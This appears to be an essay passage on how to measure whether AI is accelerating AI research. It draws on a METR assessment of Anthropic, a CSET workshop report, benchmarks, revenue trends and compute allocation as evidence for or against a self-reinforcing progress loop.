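METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic did let METR publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, which is more than outsiders usually get.

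*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on the July 2025 workshop organised by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It describes company data as patchy, which is understandable because collecting the data takes effort, publishing it can help competitors, and a company looking for investors may prefer to release the flattering parts.

Benchmarks avoid this dependence on the companies but are hard to make realistic. Toner and colleagues sort the abilities that AI research needs into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. Tests such as RE-Bench and PaperBench cover parts of the lower two levels, and the workshop participants knew of none for the upper two. A realistic test of strategy would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments. Outsiders can't use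 these unless they are public, in which case the models may have trained on them. Running the AI's experiments at full scale would also cost too much.

The workshop's participants proposed tracking several indicators together, including how large a task researchers will hand over to AI, how much companies spend on staff and computing power, whom they hire, and how far their internal models are ahead of the public ones. The participants thought that measurements of research progress and researchers' own impressions were especially valuable and fairly easy to collect. One such measurement is the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance.

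Even good data may not settle the argument over how fast AI will progress. In 2025, AI was bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress attributed this to limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software that connected models to the computer. AI has since become much better at it, so those who expected fast progress were closer to the truth on that point. But people who expect a plateau can reply that developers have automated the easy tasks first.

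### Signs of a self-reinforcing loop

The clearest sign that AI progress is feeding on itself would be that each doubling in efficiency took less time than the last, without faster growth in chips or staff. One year of faster progress can't establish that pattern. If AI made research twice as fast and the pace then stayed there, developers would have a very useful tool but no accelerating loop. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI also found acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which could have caused a jump without any loop.

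Revenue is easier to observe, but the combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even if none of them speeds up, because the fastest-growing company makes up a rising share of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share could account for at least some of this acceleration. If one company starts with 90 per cent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 10 per cent and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

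How developers divide their chips between running AI researchers and running experiments would be more informative. If thought can't easily replace experiments, developers should devote a growing share of their research computing to experiments as AI researchers get cheaper. If it can, the share used to run AI researchers should hold steady or grow. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and their share of the computing it analysed fell sharply. Within a week, researchers had moved other work onto the chips and made up about 85 per cent of the drop. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting, which fits Erdil and Barnett's view that computing power is scarce but doesn't show how much the scarcity slows research.

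A loop that included chip production would be hard to hide. Chip factories, their suppliers and the power stations that serve them would have to expand faster and faster, and this would appear in orders, construction and trade figures. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to disrupt ordinary jobs on a large scale before it greatly accelerates science or economic growth.

A software loop could stay inside a few companies for much longer. Their best models might improve enormously while employment and GDP hardly changed, particularly if the companies kept those models for their own research. Some participants in the workshop also thought that AI would need a lot of new data from other industries before it could do much there, adding further delay. Stable economic statistics would therefore be evidence against a loop that runs through chip factories, but very weak evidence against one that runs only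 through software.
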